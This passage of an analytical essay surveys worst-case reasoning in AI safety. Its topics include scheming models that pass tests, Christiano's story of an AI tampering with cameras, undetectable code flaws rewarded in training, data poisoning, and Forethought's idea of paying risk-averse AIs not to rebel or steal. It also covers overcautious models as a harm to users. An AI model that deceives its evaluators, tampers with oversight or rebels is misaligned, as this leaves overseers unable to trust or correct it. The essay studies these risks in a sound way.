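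| Reason for assuming the worst | Does it make the bad outcome likely? | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Something is searching for a way to harm you | Yes, if there is a way and the searcher can find it | Evidence that nothing is searching, or that there is nothing to find |
| Most of the available options are bad | Yes, unless the selection favours good ones | Evidence about what the selection produces |
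| A solution to the hard case covers easier ones | No | Proof that the hard case has no solution |
| Effort counts most in worlds worse than expected | No | A belief that disaster is already more likely than not |
| Many small risks add up | Not any one of them, but perhaps all together | Evidence that even the total is small |
| People plan too optimistically | More likely than the plan implies | A record of accurate plans |

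Mary Phuong, who commented on the essay, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus on scenarios where they do. A researcher who works on a hard case because its solution would also cover easier ones isn't claiming that the hard case is likely. Calling the case far-fetched therefore doesn't refute them, but it is a fair objection to someone who claims that most of the models that training could produce are dangerous.

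The last two reasons are that many unlikely failures may add up to a large risk, and that researchers tend to be too optimistic. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the team labelling an AI's training data and poison it, but guesses that there are about a hundred equally plausible scenarios. If each has a 1 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. If each has a chance of 1 in 100,000, the total is only 0.1 per cent, so the argument needs at least rough probabilities. Correcting for optimism also requires an estimate of its size. If similar projects took twice as long as planned, a researcher should double the time estimate for a new one, unless a colleague has already done so.

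### A gap in the safeguards and a bad draw

Shlegeris's central distinction is between an AI that works against its developers and the training process that might produce one. The risk of disaster is roughly a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{training produces a misaligned AI}) \times P(\text{it finds a gap, if misaligned})$$

If the safeguards around an AI have ten gaps and engineers close nine, a misaligned AI that searches well enough will use the tenth, so the probability that it gets past the safeguards stays close to 1. But if 10 in 1,000 training runs would produce such an AI, and a better method prevents nine of those ten, the probability of producing one drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The risk falls by nine tenths, even though a misaligned AI is still possible.

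People who confuse the two can overestimate or underestimate the risk. One person might notice that a misaligned model could exist that would pass every test, and conclude that training will produce it. This treats training as an attacker and mistakes a 1 per cent risk for a near certainty. Another might notice that only one action in a million would be devastating, and conclude that even a misaligned AI would probably do no harm, as if it chose its actions at random. Shlegeris wrote the essay just after noticing this kind of confusion in his own thinking.

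The second probability also depends on the AI's goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes misalignment in current systems as increasingly like "fitness-seeking", a drive to do well in training and evaluations. It describes such systems as safer in many ways than a "classic schemer", an intelligent adversary that hides its aims. A fitness-seeker would presumably look for gaps that raise its score and might ignore the rest.

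### How common bad models are

The first probability is harder to estimate. Shlegeris's example of a bad set of options comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which holds that training has more ways to reach a model that only pretends to be aligned than one that really is. If that is right, and each way is equally likely, training will probably produce a model that only pretends.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would imply that nearly all machine learning is impossible. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Of the rules that fit those 992, the ones that fail on most other problems outnumber the rest by an astronomical factor. Counting therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but such networks do generalize. Networks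 that generalize badly also exist. In another experiment, researchers found some by rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others, yet they lay close to a network found by ordinary training that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right.

This is a strong objection to counting arguments. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) makes the same point, that they are invalid without some account of which models training favours. But Belrose and Pope go further and conclude that very little reason remains to worry about schemers. The addition results don't establish that. We can tell whether a network has learned to add by giving it new problems, but a capable schemer would do as well on a test as an honest model, so good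 test results can't show how rare schemers are. Refuting one argument that schemers are likely also doesn't show that they are unlikely.

### Security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, wants alignment researchers to think like computer security experts, with what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls a "security mindset". In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post. A friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, but Schneier was more interested to learn that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

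*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. It starts from the same contrast that image classifiers show between random inputs and an attacker's search. If 10¹⁰⁰ of a program's 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave, random inputs won't hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may find one quickly. Yudkowsky's security expert adds that the search matters more than the hostility, because any process that selects strongly for unusual states can reach ones the designer never imagined.

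The dialogue distinguishes security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them. An ordinary paranoid hides the file of users' passwords, then encrypts it, then hides the key. A security expert dislikes having to assume that nobody will read the file, and so stores only a scrambled version of each password. The computer can check a login against the scrambled version but can't unscramble it, so a thief who reads the file still can't log in.

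When someone told Yudkowsky that an AI was unlikely to gain power overnight by improving itself, he answered that nobody should have to guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer has checked it. The same design works whether the probability of rapid improvement is 1 per cent or 60 per cent, so its designer doesn't need to be a pessimist.

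That is an excellent reason for a precaution that sacrifices little, which was one of Rawls's conditions for maximin. But some security requires more. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the same expert says that building a new kind of system securely takes at least 50 per cent longer or two extra years, whichever is less. She adds that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what its popular rival Ubuntu does. A developer who accepts such delays and limits has to judge that the protection is worth them.

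### Whether training resembles an attack

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that the analogy with computer security misdescribes how networks acquire their values. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none because attackers adapt, whereas a technique that gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time will keep working at that rate because the training algorithm doesn't change to defeat it. Pope accepts that users attack finished models and that a misaligned AI would be a real adversary, but he denies that an AI must withstand every possible input to count as aligned. He argues that torture or exhaustion could make any human behave badly, and that what matters is that decent people try to avoid being put in that position.

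Pope calls such a technique "very close to a full alignment solution". Whether it is close enough depends on the stakes and on how often developers use it. If they train 100 powerful systems with it, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is again 63 per cent. But this is still an argument about frequency, and it does not justify treating the technique as worthless.

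*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024) argues that strong optimization can defeat a plan even without an enemy. In one experiment, the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations with few adults. Some of the resulting populations laid fewer eggs, but in others the insects ate more of the eggs and larvae. The essay's second example is a hypothetical superhuman programmer whose trainers reward good code and penalize security flaws. If the programmer writes a flaw they can't detect, they give the code full marks, which reinforces writing undetectable flaws.

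The reply is partly right, because a wider search is more likely to find an answer that exploits a mistake in the scoring, as in best-of-n sampling. If one answer in 10,000 does so and outscores every honest one, picking the best of 10 selects an exploit about 0.1 per cent of the time, and picking the best of 100,000 almost always does, even though nobody intended harm. But this happens only because the exploit scores higher. If a program with a hidden flaw gets full marks, an equally good program without the flaw does too, so the scoring doesn't favour the flawed one unless the flaw made it easier to write or faster to run. The risk from training therefore depends on whether harmful behaviour earns a higher score, and by how much, whereas an AI that intends harm can behave harmfully even when doing so doesn't raise its score.

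The two sides agree more than their dispute suggests. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes an AI safety rule to avoid ever facing a superhuman adversary, which has no strong parallel in computer security. Pope also wants methods that don't create hostile systems, and notes that Yudkowsky shares this goal but thinks it is much harder to achieve. The two sides disagree mainly about how often training would produce a hostile AI, and neither the password file nor the parable of the insects can settle that.

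### Solving the hardest version first

Cryptographers often assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though few of them believe this about their own email. They do this because a method that keeps messages private from such an eavesdropper will also work when nobody is listening. If no method can work under this assumption, they learn that privacy requires some other protection. Alignment researchers similarly study training methods on the assumption that they have no tools for reading a model's internal workings. Shlegeris explains that they want to find an alternative to such tools, though they don't expect to be without them.

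Paul Christiano turned assuming the worst into a research method. He proposes an algorithm for training an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the AI ends up deceiving people and resisting correction. If he finds one, he rejects the algorithm and looks for another. One candidate trains an AI to make plans whose predicted results look good to people on video. In Christiano's story, the AI quietly gathers resources and tampers with the cameras, because a faked scene can look better than anything real. He didn't know whether this would ever happen, but he rejected the algorithm because he could find no contradiction in the story.

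The method depends heavily on the word "plausible", which defines its uncertainty set, the range of cases an algorithm must handle. One of Christiano's stories involved an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. It failed as first told, since the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself, so he looked for a version without that flaw. Another researcher might have dropped the story there and kept the algorithm. Rejecting an algorithm this way shows only that it doesn't solve the hardest version of the problem, not that it would be dangerous to use. In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a strategy that survives every story he could think of. If no such strategy exists, a team that accepts nothing less may overlook a method that would have worked in most realistic cases.

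The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since relied more on probability. According to a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. It wants to derive this estimate from the model's parameters, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour in a sample. The reason, according to the overview, is that training has shaped the parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. But ARC is content to learn facts about the world from samples, such as how often users ask for help with homework, because nothing has shaped those facts to deceive anyone.

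ARC also avoids one worst case that it probably couldn't solve. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a trained model's workings were scrambled that thoroughly, inspecting its parameters after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the model throughout training and record its structure as it forms.

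### Where effort counts most

Researchers may also study bad scenarios because their work can make more difference there. Shlegeris pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped function of how far progress a exceeds the difficulty h of the problem:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-h)}}$$

A small amount of extra progress raises the chance of success, p, by p(1 − p) times that amount. This multiplier is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent.

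Suppose a researcher thinks alignment has an 80 per cent chance of being fairly easy, with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a 20 per cent chance of being hard, with a 50 per cent risk. A project that helps only in the easy world has an expected effect of 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.038 per unit of progress. A project that helps only in the hard world has an expected effect of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Working on the hard world is the better choice as long as its probability is above about 16 per cent.

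This is ordinary expected value, and it can conflict with the worst-case rule. If the hard world carried a 99 per cent risk of catastrophe, the same project would have an effect of only 0.002, but a strict follower of maximin would work on that world anyway. Shlegeris concludes that anyone who already thinks catastrophe is more likely than not should aim at worlds better than they expect. Yudkowsky makes the same point in his sequel with a company whose odds of failure are 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which hardly matters. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15 per cent chance of success to 47 per cent.

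*IABIED Book Review* prefers an approach it credits to the researcher Chris Olah, in which researchers assign probabilities to different levels of difficulty and develop methods for the easy cases first, then the medium and hard ones. This need not conflict with assuming the worst, because the best choice also depends on what others have done. Easy cases deserve attention while researchers still lack low-effort methods for them, and less attention once several teams have covered them.

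### Which outcome is the worst

All this assumes that people agree on what they are trying to prevent. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He recommends the rule of thumb "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an outcome without such a catastrophe.

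Bostrom contrasts this with maximin. No action can rule out extinction, since a physical process that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago might destroy the Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst outcome of every option, so maximin favors whichever is most enjoyable before the end. Bostrom writes that it implies we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". The unsolvable mazes caused a similar problem in training, because nothing the mouse did could improve the lowest score.

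Maxipok rests on expected value and the size of the future. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, the future could contain 10¹⁶ human lives, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million of them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, objects that maxipok ignores differences between acceptable futures. In its example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make every surviving future 5 per cent worse. The government would lower expected value from 99 to 95 per cent of what a surviving future would otherwise be worth, yet under maxipok it would still be the better choice. The rule would be safe if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless, but Forethought finds the arguments for this inadequate.

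Maxipok also treats all existential catastrophes alike. People who are most concerned about suffering reply that extinction isn't the worst outcome, because a future could contain so much misery that an empty universe would be better. Consider two plans for developing AI:

| Plan | Flourishing | Extinction | Vast suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Fast | 90% | 9% | 1% |

Maxipok favours the fast plan because it has the higher chance of a good future, while maximin favours the slow plan because its worst outcome is extinction rather than vast suffering. If extinction counts as zero, expected value also favours the slow plan when vast suffering is more than ten times as bad as flourishing is good. If the slow plan carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of equally vast suffering, maximin would no longer favour it, though the expected values would barely change.

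*An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses the term "worst-case AI safety" for technical work on preventing astronomical amounts of suffering. This work would aim to ensure that AI systems don't create suffering as a means to other goals, and that conflicts between them don't escalate until they carry out terrible threats. The essay argues for the work on the grounds that the problem is important, tractable and neglected, rather than by applying maximin, as the name might imply. It suggests that preventing particular bad outcomes may be easier than giving an AI human values. It says openly that the choice between this work and ordinary alignment is "mainly a normative question".

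Facts still matter to people who share the essay's values. One commenter thinks the worst failures would come from alignment that works in some respects but goes wrong in others, and would not arise if nobody had tried to align AI. The essay's author replies that a completely misaligned AI could also cause suffering, as a side effect of its plans or through conflict with other systems, and that more alignment work might make these near misses more or less likely.

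## Who sets the level of caution, and who pays for it

Maximin, maxipok and expected value are rules that someone has to choose. But a developer can also change a system's attitude to risk unintentionally, which gives users a level of caution that no one chose.

### Caution by accident

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 language models five tasks that economists use to measure attitudes to risk, and repeated each task 100 times. In one task, the model has 10 dollars and may bet any part of it. It has a 67 per cent chance of losing the bet and otherwise wins two and a half times the amount bet. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, so someone who cared only about expected winnings would bet all 10. Some models consistently did, while others bet little or nothing.

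They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. In a typical example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the model learns to decline. Mistral, a small open model, changed the most. Its average bet fell from 5.65 dollars to 1.05. When instructed to love risk, the original version bet 8.16 dollars and the tuned version bet nothing. Across the five models, a 10 per cent rise in the ethics score, the share of test questions a model answers as intended, reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent, depending on the task.

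Ouyang and colleagues also had Mistral read transcripts of calls between large American firms and their investors, and predict whether each firm would change its capital spending. Scores ran from −1 for a large cut to 1 for a large increase. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 after tuning for all three goals, so in effect the tuned model predicted no change. They conclude that heavy tuning makes a model underestimate firms' investment. Tuning for a single goal, such as honesty, improved the forecasts. But their statistical analysis explained 87.3 per cent of the variation in spending whichever version supplied the scores, so the versions probably differed little in forecasting power.

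The estimate of 2 to 8 per cent is also less reliable than it sounds, because it rests on five models, all now old. GPT-4o, which already scored above 90 per cent on the ethics questions, barely changed. Mistral's score on a sentiment test fell from 70 to 17 per cent, and Ouyang and colleagues think this may have made it more pessimistic. Some of its apparent risk aversion could therefore come from underestimating the odds of a good outcome. Among the 50 original models, those with better safety rankings tended to be more cautious, but the ranking explained only 8 or 9 per cent of the variation on the two tasks with reported figures.

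The tuning didn't use a worst-case objective either. The models learned to imitate good answers, so the study can't show how minimax training would affect them. It does show that a system can acquire an attitude to risk that its developers never chose and may never have measured. Such an attitude is harder to notice than a worst-case objective in a published formula.

Too much caution harms the people who rely on a model's answers. *Position* (2025), a paper about health advice, argues that overly cautious responses from language models are unethical and dangerous. A patient who gets only a vague warning can't easily tell what information a less cautious model would have given them.

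### A dial for the operator

One remedy is to leave the level of caution open until someone uses the system. In an example from *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, an engineer uses data from European hospitals to build a tool for doctors, without knowing whether they will use it in Europe or elsewhere. The engineer could assume the doctors are cautious and train the tool for the worst hospital, but the doctors know more about where they work and may be less cautious than the engineer assumes.

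The proposed model therefore takes the level of caution, λ, as an input alongside the patient's data. At λ = 0, training aims for the best average result across hospitals, and at λ = 1, for the best result in the worst hospital. Values in between use CVaR. At λ = 0.8, for example, training aims for the best average result across the worst fifth of hospitals. Doctors choose λ when they use the tool.

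The engineer still has to train for every level of caution at once. The simplest method is to draw a level at random for each training step, but if most draws are high, the model will serve cautious doctors better than bold ones. At each step, the algorithm instead searches for a mix of levels whose combined adjustment improves the model for some operators without making it worse for any.

To test this, the researchers compared the adjustable model at each level with a model trained for that level alone, and recorded the largest shortfall. On a task of predicting bicycle rentals, the largest shortfall was 4.81 for a model trained on the average, 0.66 for one trained on the worst case and 0.42 for the adjustable model. Drawing levels evenly at random gave 0.72. This measure is itself a worst-case rule, minimax regret applied to operators, because a model's score depends only on the level where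 its shortfall is largest, even if hardly anyone would choose that level.

In another test, a model had to classify a handwritten digit as below five or not. The digit's colour was a good hint in most of the training data but could be useless or misleading elsewhere.

| Training | Colour hint holds | Colour hint is useless | Colour hint is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
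| Worst group | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| Adjustable | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% |

The results in the last row hold only if the operator judges the situation correctly and picks a low λ for the first column and a high λ for the others.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a similar dial for language models in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. On a safety test where higher scores mean less harmful answers, they averaged the scores of the worst fifth of a model's possible answers to each prompt. The adjustable model scored 8.54, almost the same as the 8.58 of a model trained for exactly that level of caution. A model trained for something close to the average scored 5.57, and an untrained model with the level only stated in its prompt scored 0.98. The main tests used a tiny model with 70 million parameters.

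In the same test, the most cautious model scored 9.14 on the worst four fifths of its answers, slightly below the 9.21 of a model trained for that level. But the score measured only harm, so a model that gave bland, useless replies could have done well. An operator therefore can't use the test to judge how much a higher level of caution would reduce usefulness.

The larger difficulty is that operators may not know how risk-averse they are, as *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* acknowledges. A doctor who has never thought about the difference between a risk-aversion setting of 0.7 and one of 0.8 might choose almost at random. The patient, who bears the consequences, may also feel differently about risk than the doctor does.

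### Copying the user, or offering a menu

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses AI agents that act for a user with little supervision. In its example, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The fashionable one takes no bookings, and each has a 50 per cent chance of getting a table. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre place. An assistant that knows only their tastes and the odds can't tell what either of them wants it to do.

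Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast proxy agents, which copy their users' attitudes to risk as a good personal representative would, with off-the-shelf tools, whose developers set the attitude to risk. Users may choose among several such tools. Which design is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose your financial adviser gambles your savings without telling you, and wins. If you only wanted the money, you have lost nothing. If you also object to anyone taking such risks with your savings, the adviser has failed you, and you would probably want a proxy.

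Copying has drawbacks, though. Economists' measurements of a person's attitude to risk vary with the method and the setting, so the agent may copy the wrong attitude. It may also need to know a lot about its user, and *Position* objects to giving AI companies details of people's mental health, criminal records and finances. Even accurate copying can harm the user. Someone who picks the safe option for each investment may have much less in retirement than they hoped for.

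A menu asks less of the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues take pension funds as their model, since few savers could state their own risk aversion as a number but many can read a table of past results. They suggest that developers of travel assistants publish figures such as the share of flights missed and the average time spent waiting. Suppose three assistants had these records:

| Assistant | Flights missed per 1,000 | Average wait at the airport |
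|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 3 hours |
| Moderate | 5 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Bold | 20 | 45 minutes |

Over 1,000 trips, moving from bold to moderate avoids 15 missed flights and adds 750 hours of waiting, or 50 hours per missed flight avoided. Moving from moderate to cautious avoids 4 missed flights and adds 1,500 hours, or 375 hours per missed flight avoided. A traveller who thinks that missing a flight is about as bad as 100 hours in an airport should choose the moderate assistant. The traveller can express this value judgment in hours and missed flights without knowing what CVaR is.

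When a decision turns out badly, developers could also have the agent explain that this outcome had, say, a 20 per cent chance and ask whether the user still wants it to take such risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect the answers to be more informative than ratings of outcomes, which don't separate bad luck from bad decisions.

### Risk aversion as a safety measure

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AI systems risk-averse to protect people from them. A misaligned AI might rebel because it has nothing to lose. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it. An AI that maximizes its expected resources and sees a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as payment, but a risk-averse AI would settle for much less.

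Forethought recommends a particular form of risk aversion, in which the utility of wealth w is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where a larger α means more risk aversion. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the AI prefers a sure 40 dollars to a half chance of 100. Utility never exceeds 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more to it than a few hundred dollars. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if

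$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

which is true at 394 dollars. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. Even if α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would be about 1,000 dollars a day, which could still be affordable for a very capable system.

No payment is enough if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promise. Forethought accepts that this may rule out deals with extremely powerful systems, but hopes that earlier, weaker ones would take payment to reveal that they are misaligned and to help with safety research.

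More risk aversion isn't always safer. Suppose the AI could instead steal 10 dollars with a 99 per cent chance of success. With α at 0.01, it prefers the 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars, but with α above about 0.07 it steals, because getting something matters more to it than how much it gets. An AI that followed maximin would rank rebelling, cooperating and stealing equally, because all three could leave it with nothing. The proposal therefore needs an AI that is risk-averse within limits and still takes probabilities into account.

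In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can produce this attitude. One of the colleagues, Elliott Thornley, also wrote the Forethought proposal with William MacAskill. They wrote descriptions of a character who is "risk-averse, not timid" and trained four open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they were always given such a description. The training made the models substantially more risk-averse and barely reduced their general knowledge, though the two Gemma models changed much more in their risk aversion than the two Qwen models.

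There were side effects, as in Ouyang and colleagues' study. All four models came to prefer short-term rewards more strongly. This could matter for the deals, since an AI that cares less about the future needs higher daily payments. At a discount rate of 100 per cent a year, the 10 cents would become about a dollar. The largest model also rejected every one of a set of gambles that it should narrowly have accepted. The risk aversion also spread, more weakly, to choices about saving lives and about another user's money, where it isn't needed for making deals with the AI.

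Forethought states the attitude it wants, gives a formula and defends both, so its value judgment is about as explicit as a proposal can make it. The remaining problem is whether training produces that attitude and nothing else.

### When the choice isn't the user's to make

A dial or a menu for setting the level of caution works best when the person who chooses also bears the losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the limit and cut across lanes of traffic. A self-driving car shouldn't copy this driver, even if it could do so exactly, because other people on the road would bear some of the losses.

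People who aren't reckless can also take too much risk when others bear the losses. Suppose a courier can set a delivery car to "fast", which saves the courier 2 dollars a trip and adds a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that costs other people 5 million dollars. The expected cost to others is 5 dollars a trip. A courier who bears none of that cost gains by choosing "fast", even if they hate risk. If the law made the courier pay for accidents, ordinary expected value would be enough to rule out the setting. The right response is therefore a limit or a liability rule that makes the choice reflect everyone's losses, and it needn't assume the worst case. For the same reason, a chatbot's users shouldn't be able to turn off its safeguards against chemical weapons, although chemists then face most of the wrongful refusals.

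The case for limiting risk is weaker when only the user bears it. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that a developer should offer a financial assistant that puts a client's savings into lottery tickets, but they note that such paternalism is controversial.

Developers also need a default for people whose attitudes to risk they don't know. Buchak proposes choosing as if the person had the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, if the seat belts in a shared car are broken, the driver should ask the passengers before driving with broken belts, but can make them late by repairing the belts without asking. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this default counts the harm of exposing people to worse outcomes but ignores the harm of depriving them of better ones.

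Their own pension figures show how large the second harm can be. In an illustration by the investment firm Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14 per cent, and to $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44 per cent. Buchak's default seems right for the seat belts, where caution takes a few minutes. For a young saver, it could cost more than half of a pension, so the developer should at least disclose this and make the setting easy to change.

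### What a developer should disclose

American pension rules require plans to show savers each fund's returns over one, five and ten years beside those of a suitable market index. For a system trained or chosen by a worst-case rule, the natural index is a similar system trained for average performance. With that comparison, a developer could state the whole judgment briefly, as here for the classifier that told blond from dark hair:

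| To disclose | Hair-colour classifier |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty set | Four groups: blond and dark-haired men and women |
| Rule | Minimize the average loss of the worst-off group |
| Performance given up | Average accuracy of 92.9%, down from 94.9% |
| Protection gained | Worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, up from 47.8% |
| People affected | Probably a gain for blond men, who were 0.85% of the training photographs, and a small loss for most others |

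Leaving out any row can mislead readers. A developer who reports only "CVaR over the worst fifth" might mean the worst fifth of hospitals or the worst fifth of a chatbot's possible answers, and these two choices protect different people.

The disclosure should cover how the finished system behaves as well as what the developer intended. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have a duty to test agents with different attitudes to risk before release and to publish the trade-offs. Ouyang and colleagues' tasks are short enough to repeat after every major update, which would reveal an accidental change like Mistral's. Developers can reasonably be expected to measure a system's attitude to risk before they are asked to defend it.

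Publishing an exact list of the attacks that a red team didn't try would help attackers, so developers may need to show some details only to independent auditors, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend in any case. The courier can read the record of the "fast" setting before choosing it, but the pedestrian who might be hit has no say in the choice, so auditors or regulators also have to act for people who never use the system.
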